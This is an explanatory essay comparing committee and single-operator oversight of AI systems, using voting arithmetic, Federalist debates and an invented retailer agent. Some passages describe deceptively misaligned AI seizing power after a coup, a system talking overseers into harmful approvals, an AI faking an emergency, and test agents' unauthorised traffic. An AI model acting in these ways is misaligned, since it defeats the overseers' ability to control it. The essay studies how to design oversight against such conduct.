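# Gridlock, diffused responsibility and slow decisions in the collective oversight of AI

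## What shared oversight is and how it is said to fail

In collective oversight of artificial intelligence, two or more people or bodies share the power to approve, pause or stop an AI system. They may sit on a committee inside the company that runs the system, or some may work for an outside evaluator or a regulator. The alternative is a single accountable operator, one named person who may decide alone and answers for the result. A company can combine the two, for example by letting one engineer pause a system at night but leaving the decision to release it to the board.

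Supporters of shared oversight want to prevent any one overseer's error or malice from deciding the outcome, but critics think that groups have weaknesses of their own. Members may block a needed action, leave the work to one another, keep quiet about their doubts, or take longer to decide than the event takes to unfold.

### What an overseer does

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they judge it necessary, with the aim of reducing the risks of using the system for a specific task. They call it deliberate because somebody has to give a person the job, train them and find them a place in the organisation. An intervention may be as small as correcting one output or as large as halting the whole process.

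The decisions fall at different moments in a system's life. The earliest is whether to build or use the system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the points where a wider group could decide in place of a few insiders. Later, someone must approve the training run (the long computation that produces a model), then the release to customers, and sometimes individual actions by the running system, such as a payment or a change to a database. Overseers may also pause the system or shut it down while it runs, and after a shutdown someone must decide whether it may restart.

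*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and interrupt what is happening while that can still change the outcome. By this definition, having a chance to object is not enough. The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Collective oversight is part of institutional control. Even a reliable off switch is of little use if five people must agree to press it and two of them can't be reached in time.

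In an invented example, an online retailer uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task on its own, to tidy its customer database. The agent makes one change every 20 seconds. A committee of five can stop it but needs four hours to convene. The agent misreads an instruction and starts to delete accounts that it should only archive, and it makes 720 changes before the committee can vote. A single operator who noticed the fault at the same time and reached the switch in five minutes would have stopped it after 15.

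The argument for shared oversight starts from corrigibility, a property many safety researchers want AI systems to have. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) explains it as following a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing that human. But a system that obeys one overseer also carries out that overseer's mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Requiring several people to agree is one way to tell a legitimate instruction from a rogue one. Similarly, under Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a model whose instructions come from people who are no longer legitimate should act as the company's "official processes for decision-making" would direct.

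### Ways of sharing the power

The most familiar form is the board or committee, such as the retailer's five overseers, whose members judge a case together and act once enough of them agree.

The retailer could also require the consent of two bodies, such as its safety team and its sales department. Each is then a veto holder, a person or body that must consent before an action can be taken. In a chain of approvals, the night engineer asks a team leader, who asks a director, and the director sees only what the team leader has passed on.

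The retailer could instead give each of several people the power to stop the agent on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples from outside computing. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull the andon cord to halt the whole line, and nobody may punish them for it.

Real proposals often combine these forms. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising changes by AI systems, submits each proposed change to a set of evaluators. The change fails if any evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it passes if enough evaluators approve and goes to a higher level if they don't, with stricter thresholds for riskier changes. This gives doubtful cases more careful review, but they take longer to decide.

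### Approval rules and the two errors

An approval rule sets whether any one, a majority, or all of the overseers must agree before an action is taken. Requiring unanimity can be the most cautious rule or the most reckless one, depending on the action. If all members of a five-person panel must approve a release, any one of them can prevent it, but if all must approve a shutdown, any one of them can keep the system running.

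Overseers can make two kinds of mistake, failing to halt a system that should be halted (a missed stop) and halting one unnecessarily (a false stop). The retailer suffers a missed stop if the deletions continue, and a false stop if the committee shuts down an agent that was archiving accounts correctly, causing a needless backlog.

Economists worked out the arithmetic of group decisions long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how organisations with fallible members accept or reject projects. They compared committees with hierarchies, where every level must approve a project, and with polyarchies, where any one member's approval is enough. Accepting a bad project corresponds to a missed stop in AI oversight, and rejecting a good one to a false stop.

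*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) considers two people who each independently approve a project with probability p. The project is approved with probability p(2 − p) if either person can approve it alone, and p² if both must agree. The same formulas apply to votes to stop an AI agent. If each person recognises a real fault 80% of the time, the pair halts the agent 96% of the time when either can stop it alone and 64% of the time when both must agree.

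For larger groups, the chance that at least k of n members vote to stop is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Suppose each of the retailer's five overseers votes to stop in 80 of 100 cases when the agent is faulty, and in 10 of 100 when it is not. These figures, like the retailer, are invented.

| Who must agree to stop | Missed stops per 100 real faults | False stops per 100 false alarms |
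|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 20 | 10 |
| Any one of five | 0.03 | 41 |
| Three of five | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| All five | 67 | 0.001 |

Majority rule does better than a lone overseer on both errors, which is the best argument for committees. The extreme rules each reduce one error but greatly increase the other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem behind the any-one row, which is that an action happens more often than is optimal when each of several well-meaning people can take it alone.

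No single voting rule is best in every case. Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is optimal when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and projects would break even on average without screening. As bad projects become more common or cause larger losses, more members should have to approve. For an AI system, this means that fewer people should be needed to stop it as the likely harm grows.

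The table holds only if the five judge independently and delay does no harm. Most objections to shared oversight dispute one of these conditions.

The approval rule also determines who could have prevented the harm. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if, at some point beforehand, that person had a course of action that would have avoided it whatever the others did. If nobody had one, they call this a responsibility gap. In the retailer's case, if the five vote at the same moment and three votes are needed, no member can guarantee a stop, so on this definition nobody is responsible for the deletions. If any one of them may press the switch, all five are responsible. Mohsen and Naumov recommend arrangements in which at least two parties are responsible for every harmful outcome, so that the second can guard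 against a first who is faulty or rogue.

### Response time

Response time is the time from the start of an event to its end, including noticing, informing, deciding and acting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a slightly different list for AI systems that are out of control: detection, verification, response and recovery. This list follows computer security practice, but it has no separate stage for informing the people who must decide, which can take up most of a committee's response time.

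Sharing oversight helps most with noticing what an agent does. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), oversight depends on whether the reviewer can keep up with the pace and volume of an agent's decisions and can understand them. The retailer's agent makes 180 changes an hour, or 4,320 a day. One person will not read that many carefully, but five might divide them up. Reviewers may still not understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider meaning only in a July audit.

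Sharing oversight adds the time needed to inform the people who decide, a delay that hardly exists with a single operator. An operator who notices a fault already knows about it, but committee members have to be reached, and the approval rule determines how long that takes. If all five members must agree to stop the agent, the wait lasts until the slowest one answers the phone. If three are enough, it lasts until the third answers. If any one member may stop the agent, there is no wait.

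How sharing affects the speed of a decision depends on its form. Sah and Stiglitz reason that a committee has the shortest delay, because its members judge at the same time, and a chain the longest, because each level waits for the one below. But they add that if members have to tell one another what they know, and each needs a time T, a committee of n needs n times T. Five overseers who speak for ten minutes each take 50 minutes, during which the agent deletes another 150 accounts.

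Sharing oversight changes the acting step least, because one person can carry out a group's decision as quickly as their own, unless two bodies control different parts of the switch. Some designers would use an automatic switch, with a trigger that people choose beforehand, so that nobody has to decide during the event. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this works only if people can foresee and specify the triggering events, which is often impossible when an agent is in a novel situation.

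*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, uses the term "speed-oversight gap" for systems that act faster than people can monitor, check and approve. A machine-speed event is one that does most of its harm before people can meet and decide, so whether an event qualifies depends on how quickly those people can act. One change every 20 seconds is slow for a computer, and an operator five minutes from the switch could cope with it, but it is a machine-speed event for a committee whose first vote is four hours away. Some events would be too fast for the lone operator as well. Gruetzemacher thinks that certain kinds of lost control could unfold faster than any human decision cycle.

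Slow decisions do harm only if the system keeps running in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a lag between changes to AI systems and the safeguards for them need not be dangerous if deployment waits until the safeguards are ready. A committee that takes three weeks to approve a release delays the product, but the system can't do damage before it is released. If the same committee oversees an agent already at work, the agent can do damage while the committee decides.

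### Four ways to lose 720 accounts

Suppose the retailer can shut down the agent only if both its safety team and its sales department agree. The sales department refuses because a shutdown would take the shop offline on a busy day. The veto was meant to prevent mistaken shutdowns, but here it keeps the agent running when it should be stopped.

Suppose five overseers receive the same alert and each assumes that another has called a meeting. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less because others could also act. Afterwards, each can shift the blame by truthfully saying that it was the committee's job. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner, "Not a committee, function, or title". The theory is also unsettled. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) limits itself to a single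 supervisor because its analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to several.

Shared oversight can also fail when the committee does meet. Suppose the chair, who bought the agent, says the log looks like routine archiving, and the junior member who has actually read it says nothing. The committee then votes five to nil to let the agent continue. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a cohesive group's habit of suppressing its doubts to stay in agreement. This severely affects the results in the table above, because when every member follows the chair, five votes carry no more information than one.

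In the last version, nobody does anything wrong. The overseers read the alert at once, meet as soon as they can, argue honestly and vote to stop, but they are four hours late and 720 accounts are already gone.

A single operator can fail too. That person may be asleep, mistaken, dishonest or under pressure from the sales department, and nobody else is there to catch the error. Showing that groups fail therefore does not settle much. The question to answer is when a group does worse than one accountable person.

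## One accountable person or several overseers: the case for each

The delegates writing the US Constitution faced a similar question on 1 June 1787, when they debated whether one person or several should head the executive, the branch of government that carries out the laws. In the notes published as *Debate of Executive Power (June 1)*, James Wilson of Pennsylvania prefers a single person, who would bring the most "energy dispatch and responsibility" to the office. Edmund Randolph of Virginia calls a single executive "the fetus of monarchy". He can't see why three men should lack those qualities, and thinks the executive needs more than one member to stay independent. Wilson replies that a single executive would be the best safeguard against tyranny.

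Both men wanted an executive that acted quickly, answered for what it did and didn't become a tyranny, but they disagreed about how many people that required. People who write about overseeing AI now disagree in much the same way. Many of their arguments go back to *The Federalist*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the constitution.

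### The case for one person

Defending the single presidency, Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, argues separately about speed and about blame.

He writes that "Decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" mark the conduct of one man far more than that of any group, and that each added member reduces them. He attributes this to rivalry and pride. People often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did. Once they have objected to it when asked, they feel obliged in honour to defeat it. At the retailer, a sales director who spoke against shutting down the agent at ten o'clock would have to admit a mistake to support a shutdown at eleven.

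Hamilton tolerates such quarrels in a legislature, because opposition must end once the members have passed a law. In the executive, he thinks, they hamper a measure from start to finish. Stopping an AI agent is executive work. Someone has to cut its access to the database, cancel the jobs it has queued and restore the deleted accounts, and an opponent who controls any of these steps can delay the work even after losing the vote.

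In Federalist No. 70, Hamilton argues against dividing executive power, whether between officers of equal rank, like Rome's two consuls, or between a nominal head and a council whose consent he needs. He objects to the council a little less strongly, but he expects that a faction within it could paralyse the government and that honest differences of opinion would make it habitually weak and slow. He admits that history gives little guidance. Rome's consuls quarrelled less than he would have expected, partly because they came to divide the work by lot, with one staying in the city and the other going to the provinces. A company could similarly assign each AI system to a different operator, which would divide the workload but leave each decision to one operator.

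Hamilton says that putting several people in charge tends to "conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". He thinks censure matters more than punishment, because officials more often deserve to lose the public's trust than to go to prison. But the public must know whom to censure, and an official can always say "I was overruled by my council", an excuse few outsiders will take the trouble to check. In New York, the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Each member of such a group has less to fear, because the censure is divided and may land on somebody else, and voters have less chance of finding out whom to remove. Hamilton says a man alone in office is "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected".

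Speed and clear responsibility are separate arguments for having a single overseer. Five overseers who can each stop an agent alone can act as fast as a lone operator, but if none of them does, the blame is spread across all five. A lone operator who sleeps through an alert responds slowly, but everyone knows who was on duty. A committee could publish every member's vote to show who was responsible and set up an emergency phone line to save time, but neither measure would solve the other problem. Responsibility can also matter when speed doesn't, since a company can lose track of who was responsible for a release decision that took six months.

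Both arguments recur in criticism of how companies govern AI. *A Paralysis Prescription*, a January 2026 blog post from Stanford Law School, attacks a consultancy's white paper that prescribes at least seven committees or oversight structures, including a governance committee, an ethics board and a reputation response team. The writer objects that this arrangement is slow, partly because of meeting schedules. If four bodies meet monthly on unrelated dates, and each must approve a project before the next one looks at it, the project waits two months on average. If they meet quarterly, it waits six. The writer also calls the arrangement a "veto chain" because a single objection halts the project. The complaint about blame is that committee members assume others have done the rigorous review, so they all approve the project without examining it properly.

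This writer worries that companies will adopt AI too slowly, but someone who fears a dangerous release might welcome the delay. The same bodies would be just as slow to approve a shutdown, though, if the company also required their consent for one.

Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, argues that organisations need someone who is clearly responsible for AI risk, as well as a committee. When the columnist asked managers and lawyers who was responsible for that risk, they often answered "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" or "We trust our people to use it responsibly". The columnist finds each answer reasonable but thinks that together they leave no one responsible. Organisations set up committees to gather information and make recommendations, and their members usually have full-time duties elsewhere. The columnist still considers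 committees essential for bringing departments together.

Other writers want a named person for every system. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026), a framework for managing the digital identities of AI systems, proposes a "Designated Human Accountability Owner" for each one. Every log entry would include the agent's permanent identifier, so that after an incident investigators could reconstruct what the agent did and trace the failure to its owner. Frimpong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" with formal authority to approve and oversee a system. He argues that under present rules an organisation can follow every required procedure and still have no senior executive who answers for a bad outcome. A British parliamentary inquiry into banking made a similar argument for holding named senior managers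 personally responsible. However, Frimpong at one point defines the owner as an "individual or entity", and if that entity can be a committee, the proposal loses most of what Hamilton wanted.

The person who answers for a system may also lack the power to stop it alone. Wilson told the Convention that all thirteen states had a single magistrate at their head, according to *Monday June 4. In Committee of the whole*. Hamilton counted only two, New York and New Jersey, that entrusted the executive wholly to one man. The counts differ because many governors held the title but needed a council's consent. A company that names an owner for its AI agent but still requires five signatures for a shutdown puts that owner in a similar position. The company will know whom to blame, but it won't act any faster, and it may blame someone who wanted to act and couldn't.

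### The case for several

Supporters of shared oversight begin by distrusting whoever is in charge, however carefully chosen. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", writes Madison (1788), the probable author of *The Federalist 51*. Elections are the main control on a government, he says, but experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He would divide power among offices whose holders have rival interests, so that each has a personal reason to resist when another oversteps and nobody has to rely on their good character.

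Madison attaches conditions to this. Members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on them for pay. Each department also needs the legal means to resist the others. A safety committee whose members the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss meets none of these conditions. It involves more people in the decision but provides hardly any check, and its members' votes are unlikely to be as independent as the mathematical case for majority rule requires.

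People who hold this view see some delay as the purpose of a check. Hamilton himself writes that quick decision in a legislature is "oftener an evil than a benefit", because differences of opinion sometimes obstruct good plans but also encourage care and restrain the majority from excess. Like passing a law, releasing an AI model affects many people who had no part in the decision. A release can also be harder to undo than a law, since nobody can recall a model that outsiders have copied. In the weeks between a proposal and a release, an evaluator can run another test, an employee can raise an alarm, or a regulator can ask a question. Someone planning to misuse the system must also keep the plan hidden for longer, and from more people. The Stanford writer partly agrees, granting that healthcare and financial firms may benefit from deliberate friction.

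One argument for several overseers is specific to AI: a sole overseer of a very powerful system could do far more harm than one official could in the past. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Advanced AI could replace them. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computing power to run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as a human brain.

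They describe several ways in which such a workforce could serve one person. A head of state could openly have military systems that put his or her orders above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly instruct its systems to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty, which that generation could pass on to its successors. An executive could also cite security to reserve the strongest capabilities for personal use, which would give them an advantage in planning and persuasion that nobody else could match.

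They propose independent boards with oversight authority, different teams for different stages of development, and several reviewers for all code used in building a model. Governments would be able to veto especially dangerous projects. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several people, with more people for bigger changes of objective. They accept that such rules can greatly reduce productivity, and warn that this makes the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

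If they are right, Hamilton's claim that a single ruler is easier to watch may not hold for AI. The claim assumes that other people are close enough to notice what the ruler does, and AI could replace those people. But Hamilton's argument also counts against many committees. He argues that a small council is more dangerous than one man, because an artful leader can unite its members and together they have more influence than any of them alone. His example is the ten Decemvirs of Rome, who usurped power as a group. "Numbers must be so great as to render combination difficult", he writes. Davidson and colleagues would mostly agree, since their report covers small groups as well as individuals. They want some of the overseers to sit in other companies, government bodies and the legislature, so a company committee of five insiders would not satisfy them or Hamilton.

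A lone overseer, even an honest one, can also be deceived. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who attempts a coup with AI systems that are deceptively misaligned, meaning they hide goals their makers did not intend. The coup might succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong adds that anyone seizing power this way would have to trust the AI, because they could not easily use other humans to control it.

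Ordinary oversight raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can talk any one overseer into approving a harmful action one time in five. If three overseers must all approve and each judges independently, the system succeeds one time in 125. If all three read the same summary, written by the system, it again succeeds one time in five.

Supporters of shared oversight also doubt that it makes sense to blame one person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers AI systems that run experiments. It argues that it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything that follows, because the model's developers, the laboratory and the funders all had different knowledge and control. It proposes that each institution draw up a responsibility map before deployment, listing who may authorise each kind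 of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend the system and who investigates failures. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and suggests that where many agents act on one another's decisions, the chain of responsibility may have no single end point.

Advocates of ownership can reply that they propose appointing someone in advance to answer for a system, whether or not that person causes a fault, just as a ship's captain answers for the crew. This works only if the owner could have prevented the harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* rightly argues that a human approver needs information, time, authority and competence, since without them the approver is only there to take the blame.

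Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, describe what shared oversight might need to work. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to rule on whether posts on its platforms should stay up, so they are defending their own institution. They want overseers whose decisions bind the company, whose funding it cannot withdraw, and whose fixed terms it cannot cut short without cause. They also want the overseers to judge by standards the company cannot change for convenience, such as human rights law, and to publish their reasons. By its own count, the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part.

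They apply the same test to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints a majority of the AI company's directors. They call it innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override it. Madison would probably have raised the same points about tenure and dependence. They concede that moderating content differs from governing AI, but they don't discuss one important difference. The Board judges one post at a time and usually after the fact, while the overseers of a running agent may have only minutes to act.

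### What the two sides share

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hamilton wanted one president and a large legislature, and thought that each number suited its task. Madison wanted separate departments to check one another, but he did not conclude that a committee should run each of them. *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Madison saying that the best plan may be a single executive with a council, whose advice the executive could reject "on his personal Responsibility". Both men could therefore accept one person acting while other bodies watched and had the power to remove that person afterwards.

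They also agree that speed has value. Yoshino and Lemos think legislation is too slow for AI and want institutions that can act with "more dispatch", to use Hamilton's word. Supporters of a lone operator and supporters of a committee both need clear records of who authorised what. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update, notes that when an AI agent causes harm, investigators need to determine which system did it and under whose authority it was acting. It adds that the technical tools for this, such as verifiable identities and permission logs for agents, are at an early stage.

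Some designs try to keep the advantages of both, for example by letting one person stop a system but requiring several to restart it. Whether this is worth the extra complexity depends on how people behave in groups.

### The facts in dispute

1. Do vetoes block action that is needed? Hamilton expects veto holders to obstruct too much, out of pride or faction. Madison worries about disuse as well. He doubts that an executive with an absolute veto over the legislature would use it firmly on ordinary occasions, and fears that it might abuse the veto on extraordinary ones.

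2. Does sharing responsibility make people less vigilant, and by how much? Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80 faults in 100. Two reviewers who can each raise the alarm, and who judge independently, still do better together as long as each catches more than 55. Five do better as long as each catches more than 28. Critics therefore have to show that people slacken a great deal in groups, or that they all tend to miss the same faults.

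3. Does a group hide who is to blame? Hamilton thought that outsiders could rarely untangle a council's quarrels. Modern supporters of shared oversight rely on logs, recorded votes and published reasons, which may or may not stop people from shifting blame. The single-owner view has a matching uncertainty, which is whether the named person will take the blame for other people's mistakes.

4. Do groups silence doubt? Critics of committees pull in opposite directions here. Hamilton expects members to quarrel, and the theory of groupthink predicts that they will agree too easily. Different committees may do either, so the useful question is which conditions produce which. Madison would look at who appointed the members.

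5. Are groups slower? Hamilton took this to be beyond dispute, but Randolph disputed it.

6. Do emergencies go better under one person? Hamilton reminds his readers that Rome took refuge in a dictator when its survival was in danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners who ran the American nuclear regulator with a single administrator. Those who fear AI-enabled coups have reason to be wary, since emergency power is what a usurper would most want, and an AI system that could fake an emergency would need to convince only one person.

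## The case for letting one person stop and requiring several to restart

A third view is that the retailer can set different approval rules for stopping the agent and restarting it, because the two decisions carry different risks. Any one of the five overseers could stop the agent, and it would stay off until, say, three of them agreed to restart it.

After a needless stop, the retailer usually loses some sales and can restart the agent the same afternoon, but after a late stop it may have lost accounts that nobody can restore. A long discussion is also more harmful before a stop than before a restart, because the retailer loses accounts only while the agent is running. Hamilton's praise of quick action therefore applies to stopping the agent, and his praise of slow legislatures applies to restarting it.

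All this assumes that a halted system does less harm than a running one, and that people can undo a halt.

### What agreement costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general reason for having different rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they weigh two costs. External costs are the losses a person expects when other people's decisions go against them. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people must agree. If C(k) is the external cost and D(k) the decision-making cost when k people must agree, a rational person would choose the k that makes C(k) + D(k) smallest.

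Buchanan and Tullock expect D(k) to rise steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only a few votes can turn to someone else when one member demands too much, but when everyone must agree, any member can hold out for concessions.

They conclude that a rational person would want several rules, with near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property and looser rules for ordinary public services. The book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that unanimity would always be best if agreement cost almost nothing. The chapter after that, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, says the cost of deciding is the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. When the retailer is deciding whether to stop, that cost includes every account deleted during the discussion, so the decision should require only a few people's agreement. When it is deciding whether to restart,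 the cost is only lost trade, so it can require more people to agree.

"One person may stop" can mean one named operator or any of the five, and the authors warn against confusing the two. They expect a town to spend too much on roads if anyone in it can order repairs at public expense. Leaving the decision to a single commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less.

Their theory also assumes that people choose the rules before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. The retailer's sales director already knows, and will probably want stops to be hard and restarts easy.

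### The arithmetic for five overseers

Suppose again that the five overseers judge independently and that each votes to stop 80% of the time when a stop is needed, but now only 5% of the time when it is not. The chance that at least k of them vote to stop is the same sum as before, with n = 5 and p = 0.8 or 0.05. When the danger is real, all five vote to stop with probability 0.8^5, or 32.8%, and at least one does with probability 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%.

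| Votes that stop the agent | Real dangers stopped | False stops when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Letting any one of five people stop the agent catches almost everything, but produces more than four times as many false stops as a lone operator. On these figures, requiring two votes to stop it looks like a better tradeoff than requiring one.

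Sah and Stiglitz give a condition for how many votes should be needed to stop an agent. Let f be the chance that the agent is faulty, H the harm if a faulty agent keeps running, and G the gain lost by stopping a sound one. Then β = fH / ((1 − f)G) is the ratio of the expected harm from leaving the agent running to the expected loss from stopping it. Suppose an overseer approves of a sound agent with probability p₁ = 0.95 and a faulty one with probability p₂ = 0.2. Let q = p₁/p₂ = 4.75 and r = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) = 0.0625. One vote should be enough to stop the agent if β is at least r · q⁴, which is 31.8. If β is between 0.42 and 31.8, the rule should require two.

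If the agent has a 1% chance of being faulty, letting one vote stop it is best only when the harm is at least 3,150 times the cost of a false stop. If a false stop loses $1,000 of trade in four hours, the harm would have to exceed about $3.1 million. If the shop stayed offline for a week each time, the figure would be about $132 million. A quick restart therefore makes it much easier to justify giving one person the power to stop the agent.

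These sums ignore delay, and counting it strengthens the case for letting a single vote stop the agent. Sah and Stiglitz model a polyarchy as a queue in which a project goes to the next person only if the last one rejected it. If an alert about a real fault passes from one overseer to the next until somebody stops the agent, it reaches (1 − 0.2^5)/0.8, or about 1.25, people on average. At five minutes each, the agent makes about 19 changes before it is stopped. If all five must approve the stop in turn, approval takes 25 minutes, during which the agent makes 75 changes, and two times in three somebody refuses.

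The same overseers, looking afresh, would decide on a restart as follows.

| Votes that restart the agent | Sound agents restarted | Faulty agents restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | almost 100% | 67.2% |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| All five | 77.4% | 0.03% |

Letting any one person restart the agent would be reckless, because the most optimistic of the five would decide. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem, and it is worse for a restart than for a stop because a mistaken restart may do irreversible damage.

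If restarting the agent takes three votes, 58 of every 1,000 faulty agents end up running again, the same number that an ordinary majority vote on whether to stop would leave running. The final decision is no better under the mixed rule, but the agent stays off while the committee decides, which in the retailer's case reduces the number of lost accounts from 720 to 15.

### What the independence assumption hides

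The five overseers may all rely on one report. Suppose this happens half the time, and that they then all vote as one person would. If any one of them can call a halt, the group stops 90% of real dangers, down from 99.97%. It stops 87% if a majority must agree.

They may also divide the work, so that each reads a fifth of the agent's log and only one person sees any given fault. If one vote is enough, the company still stops the agent 80% of the time. If it takes three, the reader who found the fault has to persuade two colleagues who haven't seen it, and may not have time. This is a strong argument for letting one person stop the agent.

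The 80% figure is also an assumption, since people may watch less closely when they know others are watching. The rule can also change how much evidence they require. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), an earlier article by Sah and Stiglitz, compares a two-person hierarchy with a two-person polyarchy. Each member sees an imperfect sign of a project's value and approves the project if that sign passes a chosen bar, and the form of organisation can affect the errors members make. Similarly, an overseer who knows that one vote shuts down the shop may want more proof before casting it.

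In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz show that voting with the evidence always does better than voting against it, whatever the rule, if each member's evidence is good enough. It must favour approval at least half the time for good projects and at most half the time for bad ones, and either more than half the time for good projects or less than half the time for bad ones. The five overseers meet this condition. But the proof doesn't cover members who ignore their evidence and always vote the same way, as a sales director might.

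Adding people doesn't remove the problem either. Sah (1991) compares organisations with machines built from unreliable parts. Such a machine can be completely reliable only with an infinite number of parts, which would cost an infinite amount.

### Emergency powers that expire

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, applies a related idea to governments after a terrorist attack. He wants the executive to act at once, but only for as long as the legislature needs to meet and consider the matter. He allows one week if it is in session and two if it isn't. The emergency powers then lapse unless a majority votes to keep them for two or three months. Another two months requires 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he says he has "no stake in these particular details".

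Ackerman thinks this "supermajoritarian escalator" would also change how leaders behave at the start. An executive who will soon need opposition votes has reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who are afraid to vote no right after an attack can vote yes twice and then vote no.

Because an executive might hide embarrassing facts, one proposal would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. A company could likewise make sure that the person who wants an exception doesn't control what the committee reads.

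Ackerman finds precedents for time limits. Roman dictators served for at most six months, and none of about ninety overstayed. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority begin an emergency, but every renewal after the first extension needs 60%. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60 days. Ackerman objects that the Polish emergency must then end regardless of conditions in the country, which invites officials to break the law.

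Applying the escalator to AI requires deciding whether a running agent or a stopped one is the exception. Suppose the retailer treats a shutdown as the emergency. The night engineer can stop the agent for four hours, three of the five can keep it off for a week, four can keep it off for another week, and after that the agent restarts unless all five agree to keep it off. This prevents a shutdown from continuing through inertia. But the overseers in the table would keep a faulty agent off only 74% of the time when four votes are needed, and 33% of the time when all five are. Unlike public panic, which fades by itself, a fault in the agent lasts until somebody repairs it.

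The escalator works better when running the agent is the exception that needs renewed approval. A manager who urgently wants to lift the agent's limit on deletions could do so alone for an hour, but would need three votes to extend that for a day and four votes after that. If a vote fails, the limit returns automatically.

### Halts decided in advance

A committee can also decide in advance when an agent should stop. The retailer's five overseers could program the agent to stop after 50 deletions in an hour, which would limit the damage to 50 accounts in less than 17 minutes, even if everyone was asleep. A limit of ten would catch the fault in about three minutes but would also stop the agent on days when many accounts did need to be deleted. Stock exchanges use the same method when they suspend trading after a steep fall in prices.

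*Regulating AI Agents* cautioned that a preset limit has a weakness, which is that someone must foresee the event. A limit on deletions, for example, would not stop an agent that misprices every product.

A default halt avoids part of this difficulty. It stops a system unless someone shows in time that it is safe to continue, so nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Suppose the retailer's agent needs three signatures every morning to keep running. With all five overseers at work, this gives the same result as a rule that three votes stop the agent. The rules differ when overseers are absent, because a missing signature helps to stop the agent, while a missing vote helps to keep it running. If two overseers are on holiday, the remaining three must all vote to stop a faulty agent, which happens 51% of the time. If all three must instead sign for it to continue, a faulty agent stops 99%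 of the time, but a sound one also stops 14% of the time.

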